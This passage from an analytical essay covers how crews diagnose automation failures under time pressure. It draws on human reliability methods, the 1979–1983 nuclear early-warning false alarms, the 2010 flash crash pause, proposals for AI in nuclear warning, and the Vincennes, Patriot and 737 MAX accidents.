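A misleading display therefore raises the risk five times as much as a shortage of time does. That fits Three Mile Island, where the crew had hours but the valve light misled them. A classifier that confidently gives the wrong label would presumably also count as a misleading display. The multipliers are rough, though. Combining a misleading display with barely enough time gives 0.01 × 50 × 10 = 5, which is impossible for a probability, and the method needs a correction for cases with many adverse conditions.

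### The current American method

In 2022 the regulator published a method that treats running out of time and making a mistake as separate ways to fail. NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* combines them as

P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

Pt is the probability that the task takes longer than the time available when people work at a normal pace. Pc is the probability that they make a mistake despite having enough time. They may make the mistake in detecting the problem, understanding it, deciding, acting or coordinating with other teams. Time pressure counts towards Pc because hurrying makes mistakes more likely.

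Analysts find Pt by comparing the spread of times that crews need with the spread of times they might have:

Pt = ∫ [1 − F(t)] g(t) dt

Here F(t) is the share of crews that finish within time t, and g(t) describes how likely each length of available time is. The NRC recommends a lognormal curve for the time crews need, in which most crews take about the same time but a few take far longer.

In one of the NRC's examples, half the crews finish a task in 30 minutes and 95% finish within 40. If they always had exactly 40 minutes, Pt would be 5%. But the NRC cautions that using a single figure for the time available makes Pt too low. Suppose the available time also follows a lognormal curve, with a median of 40 minutes and a 5% chance of being under 30. Then

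Pt = Φ(ln(30 ÷ 40) ÷ √(0.175² + 0.175²)) ≈ 12%

where Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a value, and 0.175 is the spread of each lognormal curve. If Pc is 10%, the total chance of failure is about 21%.

The time budget for the imaginary base has the same weakness, because it uses a single time for each step. An operator who takes 35 seconds to read the display instead of 20 has 55 seconds left, which is enough for only three checks. With eight possible causes, the chance of finding the right one drops from 50% to 38%.

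The method also limits the credit analysts can give a crew for correcting its own mistake. The crew must be able to redo the failed step, and someone must be responsible for watching for a sign of the mistake, which must appear early enough. The credit shrinks if the correction depends on the same context as the original mistake. For example, an operator who doubts a model's ranking and asks the same model to confirm it should get very little credit.

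The new method draws on broader evidence than the handbook does. The NRC has organised data on human error into 27 tables, two of which deal with uncertainty in how long tasks take. The method still relies partly on expert judgment, and the NRC has paid for a study that asked experts how to estimate the time required and the time available. Hunter, Pan and colleagues report that the NRC is exploring a move from SPAR-H to the new method for assessing events at plants. The NRC has also been trying the method on much shorter windows, including an emergency in a confined space with 60 seconds available.

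### Acting without a diagnosis

This calculation doesn't matter if one action is safe whatever the cause. The nuclear industry took this approach. After Three Mile Island, the regulator drew up a seven-part human factors plan that included procedures, according to NRC's *Section 4 Human Factors Issues*. Plants then adopted symptom-based procedures, so that crews could protect the reactor before knowing what had failed.

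A small calculation shows when an operator can skip the diagnosis. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, M the harm from ignoring a real threat, and F the harm from acting on a false one. Acting does less harm on average when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

At the imaginary base, sounding the siren for a false alarm wastes a few minutes of everyone's time. If ignoring a real missile would do 1,000 times as much harm, the operator should sound the siren whenever p, the probability that the warning is real, is above about 0.1%. If p is 20%, four quick checks are unlikely to bring it below 0.1%, so the operator should sound the siren first and look for faults afterwards.

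Firing the interceptor is different if the object might be an airliner. If shooting down an airliner would be as bad as letting a missile through, F equals M and the threshold is 50%. One good check could easily lower the probability that the object is a missile from 60% to 30% and reverse the decision. Waiting is also risky, because the missile may be real and the time to intercept it is running out. A president told of a possible nuclear attack faces the same problem, with more minutes to decide.

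Even where a safe default exists, people still have to think. In the simulator runs in Liao and colleagues' study, crews following symptom-based procedures had to judge what was happening and revise their plans as the emergency developed, although the analysts had assumed they would need no diagnosis. SPAR-H allows for this by halving the risk of a wrong diagnosis, rather than removing it, when a plant has such procedures.

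Symptom-based procedures also depend on accurate readings, and the pressurizer level at Three Mile Island was misleading. If a learned component estimates a symptom, an error in that component can lead the crew to follow the wrong procedure. The objection is therefore strongest when the action has little downside and the readings that trigger it do not pass through the part that may have failed.

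### The five-second pause of 2010

When acting and waiting are both dangerous, adding slack may help. A well-documented example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within minutes. Much of the selling was in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and trades on the Chicago exchange CME. According to FIA's *Special report CFTC and SEC hold first meeting joint advisory committee*, trading in the contract between 2:30 and 3:00 p.m. was ten times its average level.

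Many investors place stop-loss orders, which become orders to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. These orders are tightly coupled because each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next order, and no one has to approve any of them.

CME had software to interrupt such a chain. IFM (2011) explains that the software paused trading for five seconds when stop-loss orders would otherwise have produced trades below a set price range. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades. The pause began at 2:45:28 p.m., just as the contract reached its lowest price of the day.

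After the pause, selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to rise, according to the regulators' findings in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Slides from the SEC (2010), the US securities regulator, also show the rebound starting at the pause. One large seller's program had sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 and kept selling until 2:51, so the price recovered while a major source of the pressure was still active. This makes it more likely that the pause helped.

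It is still only one event, and there is no second market that had the same crash without a pause. The software reacts to extreme falls, so some pauses would come near the bottom by chance. The recovery was also incomplete, since FIA reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal but far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before. A second liquidity crisis had begun at about 2:45. An official advisory committee concluded that the pause had worked well, but FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the committee was concerned five seconds might be too short after major news.

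The five-second pause is good evidence that a little slack can stop a fast chain of automatic actions, but poor evidence that slack helps people diagnose faults, because nobody had to find the cause during the pause. The regulators published their main findings on 30 September, almost five months later, according to CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). At the imaginary base, five seconds would be enough for only a third of one check.

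An exchange can also cheaply stop the process causing the harm, whereas a warning crew cannot stop a missile in flight. Designers could still make the base's software wait before it automatically fires an interceptor, which would give the operator time to overrule it, but the wait would use up part of the same 120 seconds.

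## False alarms in nuclear early warning

American and Soviet officers had to judge several false alarms from nuclear early-warning systems between 1979 and 1983. These are real cases of crews coping with faulty warnings, which a time budget with invented numbers can only suggest. Declassified documents record the timing of some of the American alarms almost minute by minute.

### Flight times and decision windows

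A Soviet land-based missile needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, the report of two senators who investigated the alarms. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive much sooner. The warning time depended on which sensor detected the missile first:

| Sensor | Approximate warning time |
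|---|---|
| American infrared satellites | 25 to 30 minutes |
| American long-range radars | 15 minutes |
| American radars for submarine missiles (1960s) | 3 to 7 minutes |
| Soviet satellites | Perhaps 30 minutes |
| Soviet radars | Up to 15 minutes |

The American figures come from *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified papers, and the Soviet figures come from *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000).

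The time to decide was shorter than the warning time because officers first had to assess the data, and any order had to reach the missile crews before the warheads landed. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, understood that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Bomber crews had a separate deadline because they had to take off before their bases were hit.

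On 3 October 1979 a coastal radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine missile. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, took the call about it at four in the morning. He later wrote that the call made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

Most alarms were more routine. Four command posts handled them: NORAD in Colorado, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the Pentagon, and the Pentagon's backup in Maryland. Hart and Goldwater report that duty officers at these posts held 3,850 conference calls about unusual data or sensor changes in the 18 months to June 1980. Only 147 concerned a possible threat to North America, and four went to the next level, a threat assessment conference with senior officers. Nobody had ever convened the highest-level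 conference, which includes the president.

### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at all four posts showed a mass Soviet attack. The National Security Archive puts the total at 1,400 missiles. The pattern was convincing. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes it as having the signatures of an attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

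In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation for President Carter to read. Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within 60 seconds because they received data directly from some of the sensors. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. A threat assessment conference judged the attack false in under six minutes. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes to reach its own formal assessment.

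By then at least ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, the command post without the president. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. But Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that the crews of Minuteman nuclear missiles received a preliminary warning, and the Union of Concerned Scientists adds that bomber crews went to their planes. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event, but he had an interest in reassuring the president.

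The accounts agree that a simulated attack reached the live system, but they differ on how. Press reports blamed a NORAD employee who loaded a training tape by mistake, and Forden also describes a training tape. The National Security Archive calls the press version a distortion. It says the simulation was software for testing NORAD's computers and moved to the live display for reasons nobody could explain. The U.S. Space Force describes a planned software test on an off-line backup system. *Machine Failing* also describes a momentary circuit failure in a ground station that coincided with the training data, which would make the event more like one of Perrow's accidents. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the precise failure.

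Brown told Carter that the Pentagon had eliminated the possibility of a repeat by forbidding anyone to connect the test computer without first coordinating with everyone concerned and warning them. Test data nevertheless passed as real twice the following March, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March a radar site's computer treated a simulated target as real, and on 6 March an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. Before the 6 March test, staff had given every user 72 hours' notice and turned on warning lights, so the users recognised the error immediately.

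### June 1980: a faulty chip

The next serious alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June 1980. This timeline combines Hart and Goldwater's account with the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980):

| Time since the first false display | False display | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | SAC: 2 submarine missiles | |
| 18 seconds | SAC: a sudden jump, to 200 | SAC phones NORAD, which has no sign of a launch |
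| Under 2 minutes | | SAC orders bomber crews to start their engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC: 2,020 land-based missiles | |
| 12 minutes | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles | The duty officer opens a conference |
| Soon afterwards | Pentagon: 220 land-based missiles, all of which have already landed | The duty officer raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 32 minutes | | The conference ends |
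| 33 minutes | | SAC ends its alert |

NORAD continuously sent the other posts a message to check that the lines were working. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A faulty chip in the device that assembled the messages was randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and stayed clear, and its officers could not see the messages they were sending.

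Officers later told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that they had three reasons to disbelieve the screens: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that the right people had recognised the alarm as false within two to three minutes.

Ending the alert took another half hour. Hart and Goldwater report that the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference itself prompted the Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off, even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no attack. The procedures coupled the conference to military preparations more tightly than the officers' judgment of the threat required.

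The correct judgment may also have been slow to reach senior officials. In a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive, the former CIA director Robert Gates describes how Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was one minute from phoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that other systems showed no launches. The Archive places the call in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. June fits better, because the November alarm began shortly before 9 a.m. and because 2,200 is the kind of number the chip produced. If so, Brzezinski was preparing for nuclear war after the command posts had decided that their screens were wrong. However, the story is second-hand, and Gates published it in 1996.

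Finding the cause took days. Brzezinski (1980), in *Missile Warning Incident*, told Carter soon after the alarm that the Pentagon did not know what had triggered it and might have an answer "in a few days". Engineers ran the computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce the fault. It recurred on 6 June, when SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the backup post's showed 2,020. SAC's bomber crews started their engines again, and a software check that engineers had added after the first alarm failed to identify the error.

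By 7 June the Pentagon had traced the fault to the device that assembled the messages. It also recognised that the same fault had appeared on 28 May, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles and the backup post's showed 9,000 for about six seconds. Engineers had therefore taken about ten days to trace it. Even then, the suspect chip did not fail again in tests, and random 2s do not explain displays of 6 or 9,000 missiles. A week later, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), the head of an expert task force was still writing its report.

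SAC alerted its bombers before anyone had diagnosed the fault, because its rules at the time told the duty officer to do so on any sign of attack. Hart and Goldwater thought this prudent, since the aircraft would have had only minutes to escape and the crews could switch off their engines if the alarm was false. But starting bombers is riskier than sounding a siren. When reporters asked whether Soviet officers might detect the American alert and respond to it, a defence official could only hope that the Soviet Union had good safeguards. SAC then changed its rule so that, under most conditions, the duty officer would compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

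### September 1983: five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in a Soviet bunker south of Moscow. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker that night. Intel Today's *On This Day — Stanislav Petrov Saves the World from Nuclear War* (2025) quotes his later recollection of a red screen with the word "LAUNCH" on it. The new satellite system reported one American missile, then four more.

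Petrov judged the alarm false without knowing its cause. Superiors had told him repeatedly that an American attack would be massive, and he reasoned that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he spent much of his time adjusting their software, and the system had gone into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready.

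Another reason for doubt, according to Physics Today, was that ground radars showed nothing unusual. This evidence was weak at first. By Forden and colleagues' warning times, the radars would have detected a real attack about 15 minutes after the satellites did, so they would have shown nothing in the first few minutes even if the attack had been real.

The accounts leave it unclear how long the alarm lasted. Forden estimates that this alarm and three others probably lasted less than ten minutes each, but one of those three, on 3 June 1980, lasted more than half an hour. The accounts also differ on what Petrov did. Forden writes that Petrov refused to pass the alert to his superiors, while Forden and colleagues think that the warning may have gone to the General Staff automatically and that officers there were phoning him for information. Petrov could not launch missiles himself, and several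 levels of command stood between him and any decision to retaliate.

Forden and colleagues offer an informed guess about the cause. The satellites viewed American missile fields at a shallow angle, which normally reduced the sunlight reaching their sensors from clouds. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up so that high clouds could reflect sunlight directly into the sensors. If this is right, the viewing angle, which was meant to prevent false alarms, helped to cause one. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same fields from a different angle.

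Petrov's main argument depended on the number of missiles. Forden warns that if the reflections had looked like hundreds of launches, the Soviet Union might have retaliated by mistake. In November 1979, American screens showed an attack of a believable size, so officers there could not have used the same argument.

### Why direct access to the sensors mattered

Strictly speaking, no one on duty diagnosed any of these three faults within the decision window. The American officers needed to know only that the sensors had detected no missiles, and Bayes' rule shows how much that helps:

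odds of attack after the check = odds before × P(sensors silent | attack) ÷ P(sensors silent | false alarm)

Suppose an officer thinks an attack and a false alarm are equally likely. If the satellites would miss a mass attack only 1% of the time, and never report one when there is none, then a lack of satellite detections lowers the probability of an attack from 50% to about 1%. But if the officer's second screen repeats the output of the same faulty computer, it will show missiles whether or not there are any, so the probability stays at 50%.

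The officers could also tell from raw data roughly where the fault was. In 1980 the satellites and one type of radar fed all four posts directly, while the other radars fed only NORAD. The false reports came only through NORAD's line, so officers could suspect NORAD's equipment long before engineers found the chip.

A learned fusion stage could remove all three clues that officers used in June 1980. If the raw feeds went only to the model, officers could not compare them with its output. A model that had learned what attacks look like might turn random data into a plausible track. And if every command post received the same fused picture, officers could not spot a fault by comparing posts. The Pentagon's temporary repair had already removed this last clue by switching NORAD to a backup computer that sent all the command centres the same information.

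Whether a model would have made matters worse depends on where the fault entered the system:

- In 1979, a model that compared the live sensors with the simulated attack could have rejected it at once. If the simulation had replaced the sensor data at the model's input, every sensor would have seemed to agree.
- In June 1980 the chip corrupted messages after NORAD had analysed the data. A fusion model at NORAD would have been right, and SAC's screens would still have been wrong.
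- In 1983 the Soviet satellites had been in service for less than a year, so a model trained on their records would probably have had no data from an autumn equinox. By 2000 Russia had more than 15 years of data on such natural effects, which would make a better training set.

Even if designers show each sensor's data beside the fused picture, officers will need to practice reading that data and to look at it before they accept the model's output.

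### Sagan's test of the two theories

*The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, includes the American alarms among the cases it uses to compare the two accident theories. High reliability theory predicts that backups will catch errors and that the organisation will learn from them, while Perrow's theory predicts that safeguards will also create errors and that repairing one fault will not prevent the next.

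Sagan's case mostly favours Perrow. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan argued that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 were normal accidents, and that defence officials avoided learning from them by blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape instead of the system's design. He also argued that the outcome might have been worse if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

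Much of the record supports him. In 1980, a message meant to test the communication lines carried the false attack warning, less than seven months after Brown had assured Carter that the system was sound. The new software check then failed to identify the same fault. In 1985, GAO found that false events "have not stopped", although NORAD had addressed the problems that caused the earlier ones.

Brown replied that the system corrects its errors before they spread dangerously. Hart and Goldwater agreed that "the total system worked properly", because people recognised the false data and did nothing irreversible. NORAD also learned some lessons from the false alarms. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes a separate test centre costing $16 million, a new screen that showed NORAD what it was sending out, and a line-check message that no longer looked like an attack warning. NORAD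 had launched fighters in November 1979 but did not do so in June 1980.

GAO also judged the 1979 and 1980 failures preventable, which counts against calling them normal accidents. NORAD had tested software on its live computers and had not adequately checked its outgoing warnings, and a careful reviewer could have noticed both problems beforehand.

The four threat assessment conferences and Petrov's alarm were serious cases that all ended safely, but five safe outcomes are too few to show that disaster was unlikely. If each case had carried a 45% chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 5% chance of all five ending safely (0.55⁵). The way American officers reached their judgments is better evidence, because they used an independent source of information that would probably have worked again.

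Sagan's imagined coincidence is possible to estimate roughly. In March 1980 a real Soviet training launch had briefly seemed to threaten the United States. Suppose that each of the 147 possible threats in those 18 months left doubtful data on the screens for ten minutes, and that a computer fault lasts 30 minutes. The chance that a fault would overlap with one of them is

147 × (10 + 30) ÷ 787,680 minutes ≈ 0.7%

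or about one in 130. NORAD told Hart and Goldwater that its equipment sent false data perhaps two or three times a year, so an overlap would occur about once in 50 years. This probably overstates the risk in peacetime, because some faults last only seconds, but a crisis could raise it by producing more suspicious events and making officers readier to believe them. Sagan's scenario was therefore unlikely in any one year but hard to dismiss for a system meant to run for decades.

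Brown and the senators are most convincing in their reply when they point to the quality of the officers' judgment, while Sagan is most convincing when he argues that new faults kept appearing. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

### AI in nuclear warning

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes American early-warning systems as semi-automated and still reliant on people to interpret what they detect. In 2025 the Space Force accepted satellite software from a developer that advertises machine learning, which is the clearest sign that the technology has moved beyond plans.

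Other uses are proposed or still in development. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software to reduce false missile tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it was a missile. In 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit requested software to combine many sources. Agahi also describes proposals to compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles and to look for sensor readings that suggest a malfunction.

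Some of this was already being done by 1980, when Hart and Goldwater reported that the satellite system compared its detections with the signatures of earlier Soviet missiles, though it did not use a modern learned model. The proposals also would not have addressed all the causes of the past false alarms. Software that rejects objects unlike missiles might have helped Petrov, if the reflections did not move like missiles. It would not have helped with the faulty chip, and the simulated attack of 1979 was designed to look real. A program that checked for faulty sensors would have found none in either American case, because the errors came from the computers and communications behind the sensors. Monitoring the messages between command posts would have been more useful.

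Agahi worries most that AI may detect a launch correctly without understanding the political and military situation that determines whether the launch is a threat. She cites a 2025 analysis by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, on the danger that AI assessments will influence decisions without accounting for important information or uncertainty. Petrov considered this wider situation when he reasoned about how a country would start a war. But he relied on an assumption about American plans, and a false assumption could mislead a person as easily as a model.

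In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative asks all nuclear-armed states to carry out fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that engineers can test them adequately and that human judgment is central to decisions. The organisation argues that AI may undermine all three assumptions, and that keeping a person in charge is not enough if that person depends on an AI assessment or has too little time to question it.

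The article argues for reviews but gives no example of an AI fault in a nuclear system. The older record supports its argument in one respect, because even before November 1979 an independent reviewer could have recommended most of the repairs GAO lists, such as testing software away from the live computers. Reviewers today could replay the alarms of 1979 and 1980 through a copy of a new warning system, with and without a learned fusion stage, and time how long crews take to judge each alarm false.

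## Three automation accidents: the Vincennes, Patriot and the 737 MAX

The officers who assessed the nuclear false alarms of 1979 to 1983 recognized them as false in time. Crews on an American warship in 1988, in Patriot missile batteries in 2003 and in two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019 failed to diagnose the problem correctly, or did so too late to save anyone. None of their systems used machine learning, but the accidents are useful because they show people trying to diagnose complex automation in seconds or minutes, and because official investigators examined them in detail.

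### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. Aegis, the ship's combat system, detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away and tracked it accurately, but could not identify the type of aircraft, so the crew had to.

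How long they had depends on the starting point. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) gives seven minutes and five seconds from radar contact to the decision to fire. The captain, Will Rogers, learned of a possible threat only about three minutes and 40 seconds before that decision. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought Rogers's real decision window was under a minute. *Machine Failing* gives four minutes from radar contact to the decision, which roughly matches the time Rogers had after learning of the possible threat but is about three minutes shorter than the investigation's figure.

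The crew's first mistake was to label the airliner an F-14 fighter. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio query with a code, and the ship's identification supervisor saw a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner never sent that code. The supervisor had selected the airliner on a console, but the area that the query device was reading did not follow it. That area stayed over the airport for almost 90 seconds, and atmospheric conditions that morning were carrying radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the code. The main Aegis computer never attached the military code to the airliner, but several people had already heard "F-14" over the ship's internal voice network.

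The second mistake concerned altitude. The airliner climbed steadily until the missiles hit it, and Aegis recorded the climb. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, however, Rogers heard reports that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. Crew members later remembered very different altitudes from those in the recordings:

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude recorded by Aegis (feet) | Altitudes that crew members remembered (feet) |
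|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 11,000 and 7,700 |
| 10 | 12,950 | 10,000 and 7,800 |

One supervisor remembered the airliner being at 7,800 feet. The investigators traced that memory to the plane's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when the plane was falling into the sea.

The ship's large screens showed each aircraft's position, course and speed, but not its altitude. Operators could read the altitude as a number on smaller console displays, but had to compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA in the 1970s, told Jeffrey Ding, who wrote *Machine Failing*, that he had argued for an indicator showing how fast the altitude was changing. His managers replied that there was little display space, that operators already had too much information and that the radar might not measure altitude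 precisely enough to calculate the rate. Jaffe thought some of these objections were valid.

The missing indicator only partly explains the error. Crist pointed out that the officer advising Rogers on air threats had a console directly in front of him, and a quick look would have shown the altitude increasing. But that officer was also relaying reports on the air and surface battles by radio, and he trusted the operators who told him the aircraft was descending. The investigators suggested that an operator might have read out the falling range as if it were the altitude. They also suspected "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress unconsciously fit new data to the situation they expect.

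Senior officers disagreed about whether the altitude error mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching from a military airfield during a battle and had not answered repeated warnings. He added that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile". The investigators thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis.

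The best evidence that a crew could make the right diagnosis in time comes from the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away. Its captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat, partly because it was emitting no fighter radar and would not pass close to his ship. His task was easier because his ship was not in the airliner's path or in the gun battle. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, he took the aircraft for an airliner but did not tell the Vincennes, which was within radio range, because he assumed that its more advanced Aegis system gave its crew a better picture.

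### Track number 4474

A possible further fault in Aegis would explain why the crew thought the airliner was descending. Warships in a group share radar data over a radio link and give each aircraft a track number. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, reconstructed what may have happened to the airliner's number:

1. The Vincennes labelled the airliner 4474, while the Sides labelled it 4131.
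2. Aegis recognised that both numbers referred to one aircraft and kept 4131, without alerting the operators.
3. Another American ship gave the unused number, 4474, to a Navy attack jet more than 100 miles away, which was descending.
4. Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. An operator typed in the old number and read out the jet's speed and altitude.

In this account, the operator would have received accurate data about the wrong aircraft, in the normal format, so the mistake could have happened without anyone misreading a display.

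The ship's recordings give this some support. About two minutes before the missiles hit, one console had track 4474 selected for five seconds. That track was 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The airliner was flying at about 360 knots. The ship's report after the shootdown gave the airliner's speed as 445 knots, which is much closer to the jet's.

The timing fits less well. The investigators found that the altitudes reaching Rogers were correct until the airliner was about 15 miles away, after the console had selected the other track. One operator remembered hearing about a descent earlier, between 25 and 20 miles. The recordings cannot settle the matter because they do not include what Rogers and his closest advisers had on their screens. Dotterway also relied partly on interviews with Rogers, who had an obvious interest in an explanation that did not blame his crew.

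The official investigators ruled out a mix-up of tracks because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but that finding does not show whether the system had reused 4474. The Naval History and Heritage Command now presents the reassignment of 4474 as fact. It is plausible and fits the recorded speed better than scenario fulfilment does, but nobody has proved it.

### Patriot in Iraq

Patriot missile batteries were involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait just before midnight GMT on 22 March and killed both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery. About a week after that, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18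 and killed the pilot.

The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its rules for self-defence and that no single cause was to blame. One cause was that the Tornado's transponder had failed to identify it as friendly. American investigators found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

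A missing transponder reply was poor evidence of an enemy. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reported about 41,000 coalition flights and only nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened the areas Patriot was defending. If 1% of the friendly aircraft had failed to reply, that would have been 410 flights, and about 98% of the objects that didn't reply would have been friendly, before considering speed or flight path.

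Officials already knew that the transponder system was unreliable. The board found that it had performed very poorly in Iraq, as in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) describes an Army briefing that also rated electronic identification as having "low reliability" and recommended procedural methods instead.

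The classification software had known faults too. Operational tests had shown that it sometimes misclassified aircraft, according to Hawley's (2007) review for the Army Research Laboratory, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. Developers did not fully correct this in later upgrades, and instructors did not teach crews about it. The Patriot community's culture was one of "[r]eacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question," and Hawley saw automation bias in the result.

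A Patriot crew that doubted its display would have had little to check it against. The Defense Science Board found that a battery could be "very much alone" because its links to other radars and aircraft were poor. In June 1980, officers could compare a suspicious screen with data directly from satellites, but a Patriot crew had only a symbol, a transponder that did not reply and perhaps a weak connection to headquarters.

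The loss of the F/A-18 may have involved a less familiar fault. When Patriot radars operate close together and follow the same aircraft, their pulses can produce a false track that looks like a ballistic missile. *Machine Failing* takes this explanation from Theodore Postol of MIT, who called it an informed guess. His explanation is consistent with a news report in the AI Incident Database, in which military investigators attributed the shootdown to operators at two batteries. If Postol is right, connecting a second radar would have made the false track more convincing, because both radars helped produce it.

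The board recommended giving operators more control, but explained why designers had made the system largely automatic. In a heavy missile attack, a crew that stopped to question each track might be overwhelmed. Iraq fired few missiles, and the airspace was full of friendly aircraft, so the design gave up accuracy for speed that crews seldom needed.

### One sensor on the 737 MAX

Boeing fitted larger engines to the 737 MAX, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, it added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS used only one sensor to measure the wing's angle to the airflow, although the aircraft had two. False readings from that sensor led to the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 346 people in total.

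On both flights, the sensor set off several warnings at once. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. Once the crew had retracted the flaps, MCAS also began pushing the nose down. The pilots could have turned to a different checklist for each symptom. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the Lion Air first officer was looking for the unreliable-airspeed procedure while the captain repeatedly brought the nose back up. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the crew had no reason to suspect it.

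Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS movement within about four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this movement in a simulator without the other alerts that a failed sensor would set off. The US House transportation committee later reported that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond and called the outcome catastrophic.

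The Ethiopian crew identified what to do. Boeing and the FAA had sent instructions after the first crash, and about 35 seconds after MCAS first moved the stabiliser, the first officer proposed switching off its electric motor. The captain agreed. But MCAS had already moved the stabiliser a long way and the aircraft was flying very fast, so the pilots could not turn the manual wheel to move it back. They apparently switched the motor back on to move the stabiliser, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The same diagnosis would have saved the aircraft if the crew had made it within four seconds, but 35 seconds was too late, at least at that speed. The American and French agencies that took part in the investigation thought the crew's failure to control the speed had also contributed.

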